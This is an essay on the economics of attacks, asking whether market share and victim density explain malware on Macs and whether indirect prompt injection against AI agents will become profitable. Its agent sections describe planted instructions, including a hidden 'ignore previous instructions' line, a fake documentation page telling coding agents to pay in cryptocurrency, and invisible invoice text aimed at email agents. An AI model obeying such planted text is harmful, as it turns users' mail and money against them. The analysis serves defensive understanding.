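# Market Share, Target Density and When Attacks on AI Agents Pay

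## The claim that popular platforms attract attackers

In computer security, a platform is a system that other software runs on, such as Windows, macOS or Android, and malware is software that criminals write to exploit a platform's users. Malware has never been spread evenly across platforms. One old explanation is that criminals attack the platform most people use and leave the others alone. If that is right, a platform is safe while few people use it, and its owners should expect attacks once it becomes popular. The argument was developed about desktop computers, but it is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs that read mail and web pages and take actions for their users. An outsider can sometimes redirect an agent by planting text where the agent will read it, and nobody has settled how many agents there would have to be before this became profitable.

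### Few users, few attackers

A platform's installed base is the number of copies in use, and its market share is that number as a fraction of all comparable systems. The standard example for the claim that popular platforms attract attackers was the Apple Macintosh. In 2003 Macs made up less than 1.5% of the world's desktop computers and less than 3.5% of its laptops, according to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, and they drew little attention from criminals. Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that low market share was the only reason. The technology writer Ian Betteridge, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Malware and Market Size* (2008), argued that much malware exists to make money, and that an author who wants money does best in the biggest market. Ross Anderson, in the chapter *Economics* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, extends the point to phones,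 where Android took over from Windows as the most widely used system and began to collect bad apps. He adds that people who pay more for a less common machine get a safer one, though it runs less software.

The rival explanation is that some platforms are better built. It is hard to refute, because both explanations predict much the same infection record while a platform's share stays low. The number of infections is the number of attempts multiplied by the fraction that succeed, so a low count could come from few attempts, as the popularity explanation holds, or from a low success rate, as the build-quality explanation holds. Ten infections could mean a thousand attempts of which 1% worked, or twenty of which half did. The difference matters for predicting what happens when a platform grows, because good engineering may keep protecting a platform after it is no longer rare. Securelist, the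 research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, dismissed the question of whether rarer systems are really more secure than Windows XP as "a moot point", since criminals will go where the targets are. That may have been true for a user choosing a computer that year, but not for someone trying to predict the effects of growth.

A platform's small market share and its security controls can both help explain why it has little malware. In *Mac vs Windows*, the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives attributes the shortage of Apple malware largely to criminals "playing the numbers game", but also credits Apple's control over its App Store, where malware is extremely rare. It puts iOS at about 27% of smartphones, too large a share for low popularity alone to explain the rarity of malware there.

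John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, objected more sharply to the popularity view. Macs had about 6% of the US market and 2 or 3% of the world's, but effectively none of the actual attacks (Gruber, 2006). If attackers divided their effort in proportion to users, Macs should have suffered a few percent of the attacks. Another version of the claim could still be true. If every attacker picks the one platform that pays best, a platform that pays slightly worse gets no attacks at all. Gruber also replied to this version, noting that commercial software companies want money too, and plenty of them wrote for the Mac.

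Part of the explanation may be that criminals and legitimate developers had different resources available. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that choosing a platform meant investing in new skills, software and even slang. Criminals who attacked Windows could use existing tools, markets and infrastructure. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure thought Windows 7 and the Mac were about equally hard to break into, but he saw no real market in tools for attacking Macs, so attackers had to build their own. Legitimate Mac developers didn't have this problem. Gruber also suspected that Windows users, whose machines came full of promotional software, had learned to put up with more than Mac users.

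### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who accept the popularity explanation often expect a tipping point. SensePost's *apple vs microsoft as a malware target.. stop saying market share* describes the usual prediction, that Macs will reach one once their share grows, and disputes it. One problem is that "tipping point" can refer to any of three quantities, which need not change together.

The *switching threshold* is the market share at which attacking one platform becomes more profitable than attacking another. Engadget (2011) reports Adam O'Donnell's estimate that Macs would reach this threshold at about 16% of all computers. The threshold depends on both platforms, so if Windows becomes harder to attack, the threshold for Macs falls even if Apple sells no more of them.

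The *break-even number* is the number of victims an attacker needs to recover the fixed cost, which is what the attacker spends before the first victim. It does not depend directly on market share. Attackers who can rent their tools need fewer victims than those who must write their own, because the toolmaker spreads the cost over many customers.

The *spread threshold* is the share at which code that copies itself from machine to machine can reach most of the population it is able to infect. Suppose a worm tries ten machines at random before someone removes it. If 40% of machines run the vulnerable platform, each copy produces four more on average and the outbreak grows. If 5% do, each copy produces half a copy on average and the outbreak dies out. This can happen without anyone making money from it, and it was the main danger in a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance as a "monoculture".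 Anderson thinks such epidemic models matter less now that few software flaws let code spread unaided. They may matter again for AI agents. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes a simulation in which planted text passed from one agent to the next.

A thought experiment from Gruber shows how easily the meanings are confused. He imagined desktops split 40% Windows, 40% Linux and 20% Mac, and asked whether the mixture would stop malware from spreading even on Windows or would distribute it evenly among the three. The answer depends on which threshold applies. Criminals comparing profits might split between Windows and Linux and still ignore the Mac. The imaginary worm above would keep spreading on all three, since even at a 20% share each copy makes two more.

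### Share, number and density

Market share is a misleading measure of target size when the markets differ in size. Suppose one platform runs on 5% of a billion computers and another runs on 50% of a million specialised machines. The first has 50 million copies in use and the second has 500,000, so the platform with the smaller share is a target a hundred times larger. Now suppose an attack costs $20,000 to prepare, works on one machine in a thousand and earns $5 per victim. It would bring in $250,000 from 50,000 victims on the first platform, but only $2,500 from 500 victims on the second. The attacker needs 4,000 victims to break even on either platform, and market share alone does not show which platform has that many.

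Share does matter to an attacker who cannot tell in advance who uses what. The attacker then has to consider *target density*, the fraction of those an attack reaches who can be profitably exploited. If the attacker sends messages at random, one recipient in 20,000 is a profitable victim among the billion computers and one in 2,000 among the million, so the smaller population is ten times as dense. When messages cost almost nothing, the attacker can ignore density and choose the population with more victims. But if each attempt is expensive because somebody has to study the target first, low density can make the attack unprofitable however many victims exist.

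To judge a claim about the popularity of AI agents, we therefore need to know what the share is a share of, as we do with Macs. A product could have half of all agents and still have few users, while another could serve a small fraction of the world's email accounts and still give attackers millions of inboxes to target.

### AI agents and planted instructions

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions for a user. The surrounding software gives the model a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results so far. The model's reply may include a tool call, such as a request to open a web page. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the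 task is finished.

The weakness of that arrangement is that developers' instructions and strangers' web pages end up in the same text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way of keeping them separate. *Indirect prompt injection* exploits this by planting instructions in content an agent reads, to redirect what the agent does. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record.

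As a harmless example, suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a web page about a hiking trail. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to ignore its previous instructions and tell a story about a unicorn. Human visitors don't see the line, but the agent reads it, and if it complies, the user gets the story instead of a summary. Khodayari and colleagues found a story-telling template of this sort on 1,463 real web pages, all belonging to two hosts.

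How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's *authority*, meaning what it can do without asking a person. If an agent can only write summaries, an attacker can make it write a bad one. If it can send mail, the attacker could plant a line telling it to send copies of the user's messages, and if it has a payment card, a line telling it to send money. The security company Forcepoint, in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, draws the same contrast between a low-risk browser assistant that summarises and a high-impact target that runs commands or makes payments. Users can change an agent's authority with a setting. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found that a rival browser extension could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by forging a mouse click. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity,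 and as critical once the user had let the assistant act without asking. That attack used a fake click rather than planted text, but greater authority increases the potential harm from an injection in the same way.

### An old question in a new setting

Agents are easy enough to break that researchers now do it routinely. Constantin counted four such demonstrations, including Manifold's, by four separate research teams in about ten days of July 2026. The 2026 survey of agent threats cites tests in which 50 to 80% of attacks on commercial coding agents succeeded. The next update is unlikely to remove the weakness. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." The economics also look attractive to attackers. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that an attacker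 has to poison a shared page or document only once, and the text can then act on many agents with no further effort. As with mass malware, most of the expense comes at the start, with very little per victim.

Yet there are almost no documented cases of criminals making money this way on a large scale. Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to get promoted by AI assistants, with few advanced attempts at theft. Its security researchers concluded that attackers had not yet used the published techniques at scale. Criminals have begun to try. Zscaler, a security company, found a fake page of software documentation that told coding agents to buy a licence key with cryptocurrency. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the sum the page requested. *Prompt Injection Goes After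 the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 fraudsters added invisible text for email agents to false invoices of around $88,000. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. None of these cases establishes that an agent handed over money.

According to Risky Business' *Malware to Bite Apple in 2009* (2009), by 2008 researchers were disclosing flaws in the Mac's operating system at a rate that rivalled Windows, and a moderately skilled person could exploit one. Profiting from the break-in was harder, because a criminal also needed malware that did something useful on a Mac and a *cash-out*, a way of turning stolen access, data or payments into money he could keep.

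Google's researchers similarly explain the current scarcity of attacks in terms of effort and reward. They say that injection used to be difficult and that hijacked systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably, but they expect both conditions to change. The low number of crimes has several possible explanations, however, as the low number of Mac infections did. Agents may be too few, or have too little authority, to be worth attacking. An injection written for one product may fail on another. Or the defences may be working, in which case growth in the number of agents would matter much less than the popularity argument implies.

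### Kinds of evidence

Distinguishing these readings takes several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, and can reveal that two people arguing about a tipping point mean different thresholds. But their numbers are only as accurate as their inputs. O'Donnell's 16%, for example, assumes that virus scanners on PCs catch 80% of attacks and that no Mac user runs a scanner.

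Historical cases show what criminals did when real money was at stake, but no single case isolates the effect of market share because other conditions changed at the same time. While the Mac's share was rising, for example, Windows was getting harder to attack and the criminal trade was maturing. Statistical studies compare many systems and can hold some of those differences constant, but they are limited by gaps in their data. Rik Farrow, in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), describes a large Symantec dataset collected from millions of Windows machines. It contained little information about Macs, partly because few Mac owners had installed the software that would have reported an infection.

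People are planting instructions for AI agents on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and traced about 81% of the injections in their main sample to the site operators themselves. Across all their sources, only 13 of some 15,000 injections were designed to steal data. But a scan of public pages misses email and private documents, and it cannot show whether any agent obeyed or any user lost money.

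Controlled tests measure whether agents obey injected instructions. When Zscaler ran its own agent against the fake documentation page, 4 of 26 models made the payment, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. But the experimenter chooses the conditions, which sometimes favour the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), an account of a public competition with 41 scenarios, acknowledges that real attackers usually know less about an agent's tools and conversation than the contestants did. Finally, counts of subscribers or downloads help estimate the installed base, but they omit the number that matters to a thief, which is how many of those people let an agent spend money or send mail without asking first.

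## Models of the attacker's choice between platforms

The 16% estimate of the Mac's switching threshold comes from *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008), a three-page article by a researcher at Cloudmark, an email security company. O'Donnell asked where all the Macintosh malware was and used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to predict when it would arrive. Economists have since built larger models, in which computer users and platform owners respond to the attackers.

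### O'Donnell's equation

Imagine a criminal who can write malware for Windows or for the Mac, but has time for only one. Let f be the fraction of computers that are not Macs, which leaves 1 − f for Macs, and let d be the fraction of attacks that antivirus software on Windows stops. O'Donnell assumed that only Mac users went without antivirus software and that every victim was worth the same amount, v. Windows then offers the criminal (1 − d)fv, and the Mac offers (1 − f)v. Andy Greenberg explained the next step in a 2012 Forbes article, which the news site MacSurfer reproduced. Criminals would start attacking Macs when the two amounts were equal:

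(1 − d)fv = (1 − f)v

The value v cancels. Solving for f gives 1/(2 − d), so attackers should switch to Macs when the Mac market share passes (1 − d)/(2 − d). O'Donnell put d at 80%, which makes f five-sixths and the threshold one-sixth, or 16.7%. For example, if 100 of 600 computers are Macs, an attack on Macs succeeds on all 100, and an attack on the other 500 computers succeeds on a fifth of them, which is also 100.

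O'Donnell gave the newsletter TidBITS a rougher, more memorable version. He said profitable Mac malware would appear when the rate at which an author could reliably compromise PCs came close to the Mac's market share. This approximates the equation, which sets the success rate on PCs equal to the number of Macs per PC, because that ratio is close to the Mac's market share while Macs are rare.

The result depends heavily on how good Windows antivirus software is:

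| Windows attacks stopped | Windows attacks that succeed | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 85% | 15% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Greenberg recalculated the threshold in April 2012, after the Flashback malware had infected hundreds of thousands of Macs at a market share of about 11%. In an AV-Comparatives test that March, antivirus products caught between 93.1% and 99.7% of 300,000 samples. Using 93% in the equation, he got a threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years earlier. O'Donnell agreed that the threshold had fallen, and told Greenberg that antivirus programs had become more effective than he had expected. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports O'Donnell's estimate, from an interview, that at 90% detection attackers would turn to the Mac at a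 share of about 6%. This doesn't match his equation, which gives 9.1% at that detection rate and reaches 6% only when detection is nearly 94%.

The 93% figure may overstate how well PCs were protected. O'Donnell's 80% referred to new variants of malware, and a criminal can keep altering a program until scanners miss it, so a test on collected samples may overstate detection. The recalculation also assumes that every PC has antivirus software. If only 80% of PCs had it and it caught 93% of attacks, it would stop 74% of attacks on PCs, and the threshold would be about 20%, higher than O'Donnell's original threshold.

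### Whose defences stop 80%?

In *Malware and Market Share* (2016), Daniel Arce, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, gives an example, attributed to O'Donnell, with different numbers. Windows has 85% of the market, and the Mac has 4% and stops 80% of attacks. Criminals stay on Windows as long as (1 − p) × 85 is greater than 0.2 × 4, where p is the fraction of attacks that Windows stops, so Windows would have to stop about 99% of attacks before they left. If the Macs had no defences, as in the equation above, the figure would be about 95%.

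FutureFive quotes O'Donnell's article as saying that the Mac would not appeal to attackers until it made up "1/6th of the market for client systems". His equation gives that figure when Macs are undefended and the detection rate on Windows is 80%. If Macs also stopped 80% of attacks, Windows would have to stop 96% for the threshold to stay at one-sixth.

As Arce describes the game, users choose which platform to protect, and O'Donnell looked for the conditions under which attacking one platform is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it pays best whatever users do. If users protect Windows, the attacker compares (1 − d)f from attacking Windows with 1 − f from attacking Macs. If they protect Macs, he compares f with (1 − d)(1 − f), which favours Windows even more. So while Macs have less than a sixth of the market, attacking Windows pays better whichever platform users protect. Above a sixth,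 the better target depends on which one they protect. This is a weaker claim than the popular one that attackers move to Macs at 16%. If both platforms stop the same fraction of attacks, Windows remains the better target until Macs reach half the market.

### Changing the assumptions

O'Donnell told Greenberg that he had oversimplified the model for clarity, among other things by assuming that every computer is equally valuable to infect. He contrasted a control system for Iranian centrifuges with "Grandma's PC", and he told Computerwoche that the assumption was less likely to hold between a PC and a phone. The equation can easily be changed to account for unequal values. If an infected Mac is worth twice as much as an infected Windows PC, the threshold at 80% detection falls from 16.7% to 9.1%. If it is worth half as much, the threshold rises to 28.6%. Antivirus software on Macs has the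 same effect as a lower value, so a scanner that stopped half of all attacks on Macs would also raise the threshold to 28.6%.

The missing cost of switching platforms also matters. Tikkanen told Scientific American that new malware could cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars, and Savage saw "quite a bit of inertia" in the criminal trade built around Windows. SensePost argues that the relevant measure is a platform's share of developers, because Microsoft had made a deliberate effort to make Windows easy to write for. On that view, the Mac would still be expensive to attack if it gained users but not programmers.

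Suppose that an attack would earn a criminal $1 million if it succeeded on every computer he could reach, and that switching to the Mac costs him $100,000. At 80% detection on Windows, this cost raises the threshold Mac share from 16.7% to 25%. At 25%, Macs earn him $250,000 less the $100,000, and Windows earns him a fifth of $750,000, so both leave him with $150,000. A criminal who could reach ten times as many computers would pay the same $100,000 and switch at 17.5%. The threshold therefore varies even among criminals who face the same two platforms, and those with the widest reach should switch first.

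The right market share to use in the equation is also unclear. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) compares two measures. Gartner, a research firm that counts sales of new computers, put the Mac at 9.7% at the end of 2010. Pingdom, a company that counted visits to popular websites, found shares between 11.7% and 17.6% a few months later in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Sales figures don't reflect that people often keep Macs longer than PCs. The Mac was well short of one-sixth by Gartner's count but had passed that share in some places by Pingdom's. An attacker should care about the Mac's share of the machines he can reach, which could be much higher for someone who writes fraudulent messages in English than for someone who scans the whole internet.

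The FutureFive writer, from the antivirus company ESET, was not convinced that game theory could justify "an arbitrary figure", but he thought O'Donnell had made a strong case that malware authors go where the profit is. Both judgements seem right. Plausible changes to the inputs move the threshold from under 5% to half the market, so 16% is not a reliable figure for phones or AI agents. But across all these inputs, a platform becomes a better target as its share grows and as its rival's defences improve, and a worse one as its own defences improve.

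### Criminals who get in each other's way

The criminals in O'Donnell's model all make the same comparison, so they would all leave Windows as soon as the Mac passed the threshold. Real criminals also compete with each other. Two thieves cannot both empty the same bank account, and stolen card numbers sell for less when the market is full of them. When many criminals target the same victims, each earns less, and a small platform that no one else is attacking becomes more attractive.

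In the extreme case of crowding, the attackers on a platform divide its takings equally. Suppose Macs have 5% of the market and Windows antivirus software stops 80% of attacks. Of every 100 computers, an attack can succeed on 5 Macs and on 19 of the 95 Windows machines. Attackers would switch platforms until they all earned the same, with 5 in every 24 of them, about 21%, targeting the Mac. There would be no tipping point, because attackers would always divide themselves in proportion to the exposed machines. This makes Gruber's puzzle about the missing Mac attacks harder to explain, because the Mac's share of attacks should have been larger than its market share.

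A cost of switching brings back the threshold, but at a lower level. Suppose the market is again worth $1 million and switching costs $100,000, but 20 criminals now divide the takings from Windows. The first to leave has every Mac to himself. Leaving pays once Macs reach about 11% of the market, compared with 25% for a criminal with no rivals. At 11%, he would make roughly $9,000 either way. More crowding lowers the threshold further, but never below 10%, where the takings from Macs only just cover the cost of switching. If many criminals crowded into Windows in the 2000s and almost none tried the Mac, then either switching was expensive compared with what they could have made from Macs, or they were not competing very closely for victims.

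### Users who leave an unsafe platform

O'Donnell took market share as given, but customers can respond to attacks by buying something else, so a platform's share may depend on its security. In *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry* (2010), Galbreth and Shor model two software firms whose customers weigh quality, price, fit with their own tastes and the expected loss from an attack. They assume that the chance of a successful attack on a product never falls, and may rise, as more customers buy it, so each new customer may make the product slightly less secure for the others. They compare attackers to a professional thief who practises on the most popular models of safe, so the best-built safe may not be the best place for valuables.

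Under these assumptions a firm with worse technology can survive, because its small market is unattractive to attack. One chief technology officer told an author that his company had left a popular product for this reason. With the big product, he said, "everything we get, an army of hackers and script-kiddies gets, too." Firms also have a reason to tolerate attackers. If fear of attack keeps customers from crowding onto the leading product, the firms compete less on price and one or both may earn more. Galbreth and Shor find that firms in fierce competition are therefore less likely to invest in security than a monopolist or a firm with its own niche. They assume, rather than derive, that attackers prefer popular products, citing evidence such as the growth in attacks on the Firefox browser as its share rose.

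Arce's 2016 paper lets users and attackers choose at the same time. There are two platforms, and each has a *vulnerability*, the chance that an attack on it succeeds. An attacker's reward is the platform's vulnerability multiplied by its market share, and he gets it only if users have chosen the platform he targets. Share therefore counts twice, once in the size of the reward and once in the chance of getting it. If s is the first platform's share, attackers are indifferent between the two when s² times its vulnerability equals (1 − s)² times the other's. Rearranged, this gives

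s/(1 − s) = √(rival's vulnerability ÷ own vulnerability)

If attacks succeed 4% of the time on the first platform and 16% of the time on its rival, the first platform is four times as hard to attack. The ratio of their user numbers is the square root of four, so the first platform has twice as many users as its rival, or two-thirds of the market. Arce concludes that leaders must spend more and more on security to hold their position.

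The square root comes from counting share twice. If share counted only once, as it does in O'Donnell's equation, attackers would be indifferent when the first platform had 80% of the market. Arce reports in a later paper, *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019), that the square-root relation holds whatever form users' benefits from a large platform take. That is correct for attackers, but users would not necessarily settle at that share. In the 2016 paper, a user's benefit is the platform's share divided by its rival's, multiplied by the chance of surviving an attack if attackers choose that platform. If the larger platform had a two-thirds share, its users would get 0.96 × 2, or 1.92, even if every attacker targeted it, while users of the smaller one would get 0.5. Everyone would move to the larger platform, so the split would not last. Under Arce's conditions for a lasting split,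 the larger platform can have at most about 59% of users.

The desktop market in 2016 was very different, with shares that Arce cites as 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac. For the square-root formula to produce those shares, Macs would have to be nearly 150 times as vulnerable as Windows machines, but Tikkanen thought the two were about equally hard to break into. Price, habit and the supply of software presumably explain most of the difference. The formula is better read as describing how security could affect market share if little else did.

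Arce also finds, more surprisingly, that making a platform more secure leads criminals to target it more. Suppose, within his conditions, that attacks succeed 60% of the time on one platform and 80% on the other. The first platform has 53.6% of the users and draws 71% of the attacks. If better security cuts its rate to 55%, its share of users rises to 54.7%, but its share of attacks rises to 78%. Of every 100 attacks across both platforms, about 43 succeed against the first platform both before and after the improvement. Attackers target the safer platform more because Arce considers only outcomes in which both platforms keep some users, and a safer platform would attract everyone unless attackers followed users there.

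### Platforms that choose their defences

A platform's owner can also respond by changing how much it spends on security. Arce reports that Garcia, Sun and Shen published a model in 2014 in which two platforms set their prices and security over time. They define security as the chance that a randomly chosen hacker attacks the other platform, so any gain in security for one platform is a loss for the other. If hackers care little about market share, they spread their attacks more evenly, and the larger platform can use security to keep or extend its lead. If they care a great deal, defending the larger platform becomes expensive. The smaller one can then offer better security at a lower price, and the two move towards equal shares.

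Attackers may even keep a market from becoming a monopoly. *Impact of Cyberattacks by Malicious Hackers on the Competition in Software Markets* (Sen, Verma and Heim, 2020) also models two platforms competing in the presence of hackers. According to Arce, it finds that one platform takes the whole market when there are no hackers, but that both can survive when hackers attack both. Arce's 2019 paper reaches the related conclusion that platforms that set their own security can coexist as long as no user would gain by switching.

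In *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026), platforms decide how intensively to monitor for intrusions, users pick a platform and attackers pick a target. An attacker who gets past the monitoring gains the amount at stake, and one who doesn't loses the same amount. Either way, he pays the cost of the attack. If the stake is 100, the cost is 10 and a platform monitors 30% of the time, his expected profit is 70 − 30 − 10 = 30. At 60% monitoring, he can expect to lose 30.

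Arce's model does not establish the abstract's claim that hackers target a platform more as its market share grows, regardless of its defences. In the model, a platform that gains users becomes a better target only if the expected profits from attacking the two platforms add up to more than zero. If both monitor 60% of the time, as in the example, gaining users makes a platform a worse target. Arce acknowledges that he cannot determine in advance which will happen, so he turns to empirical studies and finds no evidence against the claim. He calls the attraction of size the Sutton Effect, after the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. However, most of the studies he cites concern large or wealthy organisations, and a criminal might prefer a rich company without caring how popular its software is. The study most relevant to platforms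 examines the software that runs websites.

If size does attract attackers, better defence deters them directly but also attracts them by bringing in users. Suppose two platforms with equal shares each monitor 30% of the time, with the stakes and costs above, so that attackers are indifferent between them. One platform then raises its monitoring to 32%, and the expected profit from attacking it falls from 30 to 26. If its share stays at 50%, attackers prefer the rival. If its share rises to 53.6% because of the improvement, they are indifferent again, and above that share the better-defended platform becomes the better target. Arce does not establish which effect is usually stronger, because that depends on how many people choose a platform for its security, which his equations do not determine.

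He also finds that the two platforms' defences move together, since a platform whose rival improves has to improve as well to keep its users. But in the model, an owner who expects more users has a reason to increase monitoring only if the platform's share of all attacks is greater than half the cost of monitoring divided by the amount at stake. If monitoring costs 20 and the stake is 100, that share must be more than 10%. A platform that criminals have always ignored could therefore grow for some time before its owner had a financial reason to defend it better.

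### Cheaper attacks and better detection

Arce applies the model to artificial intelligence in two ways. He first assumes that AI lowers the cost of both attack and defence. Cheaper defence leads a platform to monitor more, and cheaper attacks on a platform draw more attackers to it. When both costs fall, both sides have a reason to do more, and the method cannot determine which side gains the advantage. He then allows monitoring to miss some attacks. Better detection gives attackers less reason to target a platform, so AI that catches more intrusions would deter them even if it did not affect users' choices.

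Cheaper attacks can shift attackers towards either the larger or the smaller platform, depending on which cost falls. If the cost of attacking a given platform falls by the same amount on both, attackers in Arce's model shift towards the one with more than half of the users. A fall in the cost of switching platforms, which Arce leaves out, has the opposite effect. If AI made it cheap to adapt Windows malware for the Mac, the threshold in the $1 million example would fall from 25% towards 16.7%, and the smaller platform would lose some of its protection.

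Arce lists indirect prompt injection among the ways AI gives attackers more targets, but he does not model it. Modeling it would require adding an option not to attack, as well as changing the costs. In both O'Donnell's model and Arce's, every attacker must attack one of the two platforms, even if he expects to lose money on both. Whether to attack at all is the most important choice for mass injection, because a criminal who finds AI agents unprofitable can carry on with ordinary fraud.

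## Models of victim density and the cost of starting an attack

An attacker will act only if he expects a profit, and most potential targets would earn him nothing. Some have no money, some won't fall for the trick, and some have banks that will stop the payment. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft worked out how this affects a criminal's profits. He treated the attacker like a doctor screening for a rare disease, who has to tell the few real cases from the many people who merely look like them.

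### The break-even density

Herley calls a person *viable* if attacking them yields a net gain, G. Attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, C. Viability requires that the attacker can cash out, so an attack that steals a banking password counts as a failure if the thief can't move the money irreversibly. The target density, d, is the fraction of the population that is viable.

Suppose the attacker goes after all N people in a group. The viable ones earn him dNG and the others cost him (1 − d)NC, so he makes a profit if dG is greater than (1 − d)C. Rearranged, this gives

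d > C/(G + C)

If a viable victim is worth $2,000 and a failed attempt costs $20, the break-even density is 20/2,020, or about 1%. An attacker who tried everyone in a town of 10,000 people with 50 viable victims would gain $100,000 from them and lose $199,000 on everyone else. With 150 viable victims, he would gain $300,000 and lose $197,000. If attempts cost nothing, a single viable victim is enough for a profit. Herley gives spam as an example that comes close to this.

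### Choosing the likeliest victims

Below the break-even density, an attacker can still make money if he can pick out the better prospects. In Herley's model, he gives everyone a score based on what he can observe, such as their address or employer, and attacks those above some cut-off. A viable person he attacks is a *true positive*, and a non-viable person he attacks is a *false positive*. The true positive rate is the number of true positives divided by the number of viable people, and the false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of non-viable people. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. It is steep at first, because the people with the highest scores are mostly viable, and flattens as the attacker lowers the cut-off.

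He should stop when the next few people on the list would cost as much as they earned. This happens where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

When density falls, this slope rises, and the attacker has to move to the steep part of the curve, where he attacks only the people most likely to be viable. There are then fewer viable people, and he catches a smaller fraction of them. The table applies the formula to 100 million people, with the same $2,000 and $20. As in Herley's model, the scores of viable and non-viable people are assumed to form two overlapping bell curves. Given one viable and one non-viable person, this attacker would rank them correctly 95% of the time.

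| Density | Viable people | Fraction of them attacked | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 88% | 880,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 57% | 57,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 21% | 2,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 35 |

Density falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of victims falls by factors of about 15, 27 and 60. It falls even faster for attackers with poorer judgement. Herley finds that for an attacker who ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time, a drop in density from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

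Better judgement about whom to attack would help, but the attacker may need hundreds of examples of viable victims to learn to recognize them, and these are hard to find when such victims are rare. He may also run out of money before he finds one. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success.

Variety among victims protects them in the same way rarity does. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker catches 34% of the viable victims when they all share one weakness. If the same people had 20 different weaknesses, each needing its own attack, he would catch about 2%. An attacker who pays for each attempt therefore has a strong reason to prefer victims who all use the same platform, even if the total number of vulnerable people stays the same.

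Herley also uses the model to explain why scammers say they are from Nigeria even though the story is notorious. In an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named other West African countries. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up hours of the scammer's time. Herley argues that an absurd story saves time by putting off people who would become suspicious before they paid.

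*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a commentary on the website Cognition and Culture, objects that Herley had no data on success rates. He counted emails sent, so unsuccessful beginners may send most of the Nigerian ones while a few scammers with better stories make more money. Scammers may also be copying friends and relatives who did well, or they may really be in Nigeria, with accomplices there who can impersonate officials when a victim visits. The lack of data also affects the rest of the model. The break-even formula is simple accounting, and the number of victims falls faster than density whatever the curve's shape, but the size of the fall depends on bell curves that Herley assumed for convenience and did not fit to any criminal's records.

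### Attacks that scale

Two years earlier, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) had divided attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. An attack is *scalable* if doubling that number less than doubles the cost. Spam is scalable because most of its cost lies in setting up. An attack is non-scalable if the cost also doubles, as it does when someone has to research each victim.

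Herley compared mass attacks with attacks carried out by hand, using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid someone the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, that person would have to make about 900,000 times as much per person targeted. Personal attention improves the success rate by far less than that. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and tailored ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. An attacker who works by hand therefore needs victims who are much richer than average and whose wealth is visible from outside. Few people qualify, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth.

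By the same figures, each email in the spam campaign earned $0.000008. Making it 4.5 times as effective would have added $0.000028, so tailoring would have paid only if it cost less than that per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 to generate a tailored email with a language model. An hour at the minimum wage costs roughly 1,800 to 3,600 times as much, but the language model still costs 70 to 140 times what tailoring would have added per email in that campaign. Tailoring at that cost would pay in a fraud whose generic emails earned around a tenth of a cent each.

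### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Dinei Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a year. People in security often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, but if that were true of everyone online, anyone with a bad password would lose an account. Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks in bulk earns the average return over everyone he attacks. A weakness may therefore not be worth looking for in a million strangers, even if it would be easy to exploit in one known person.

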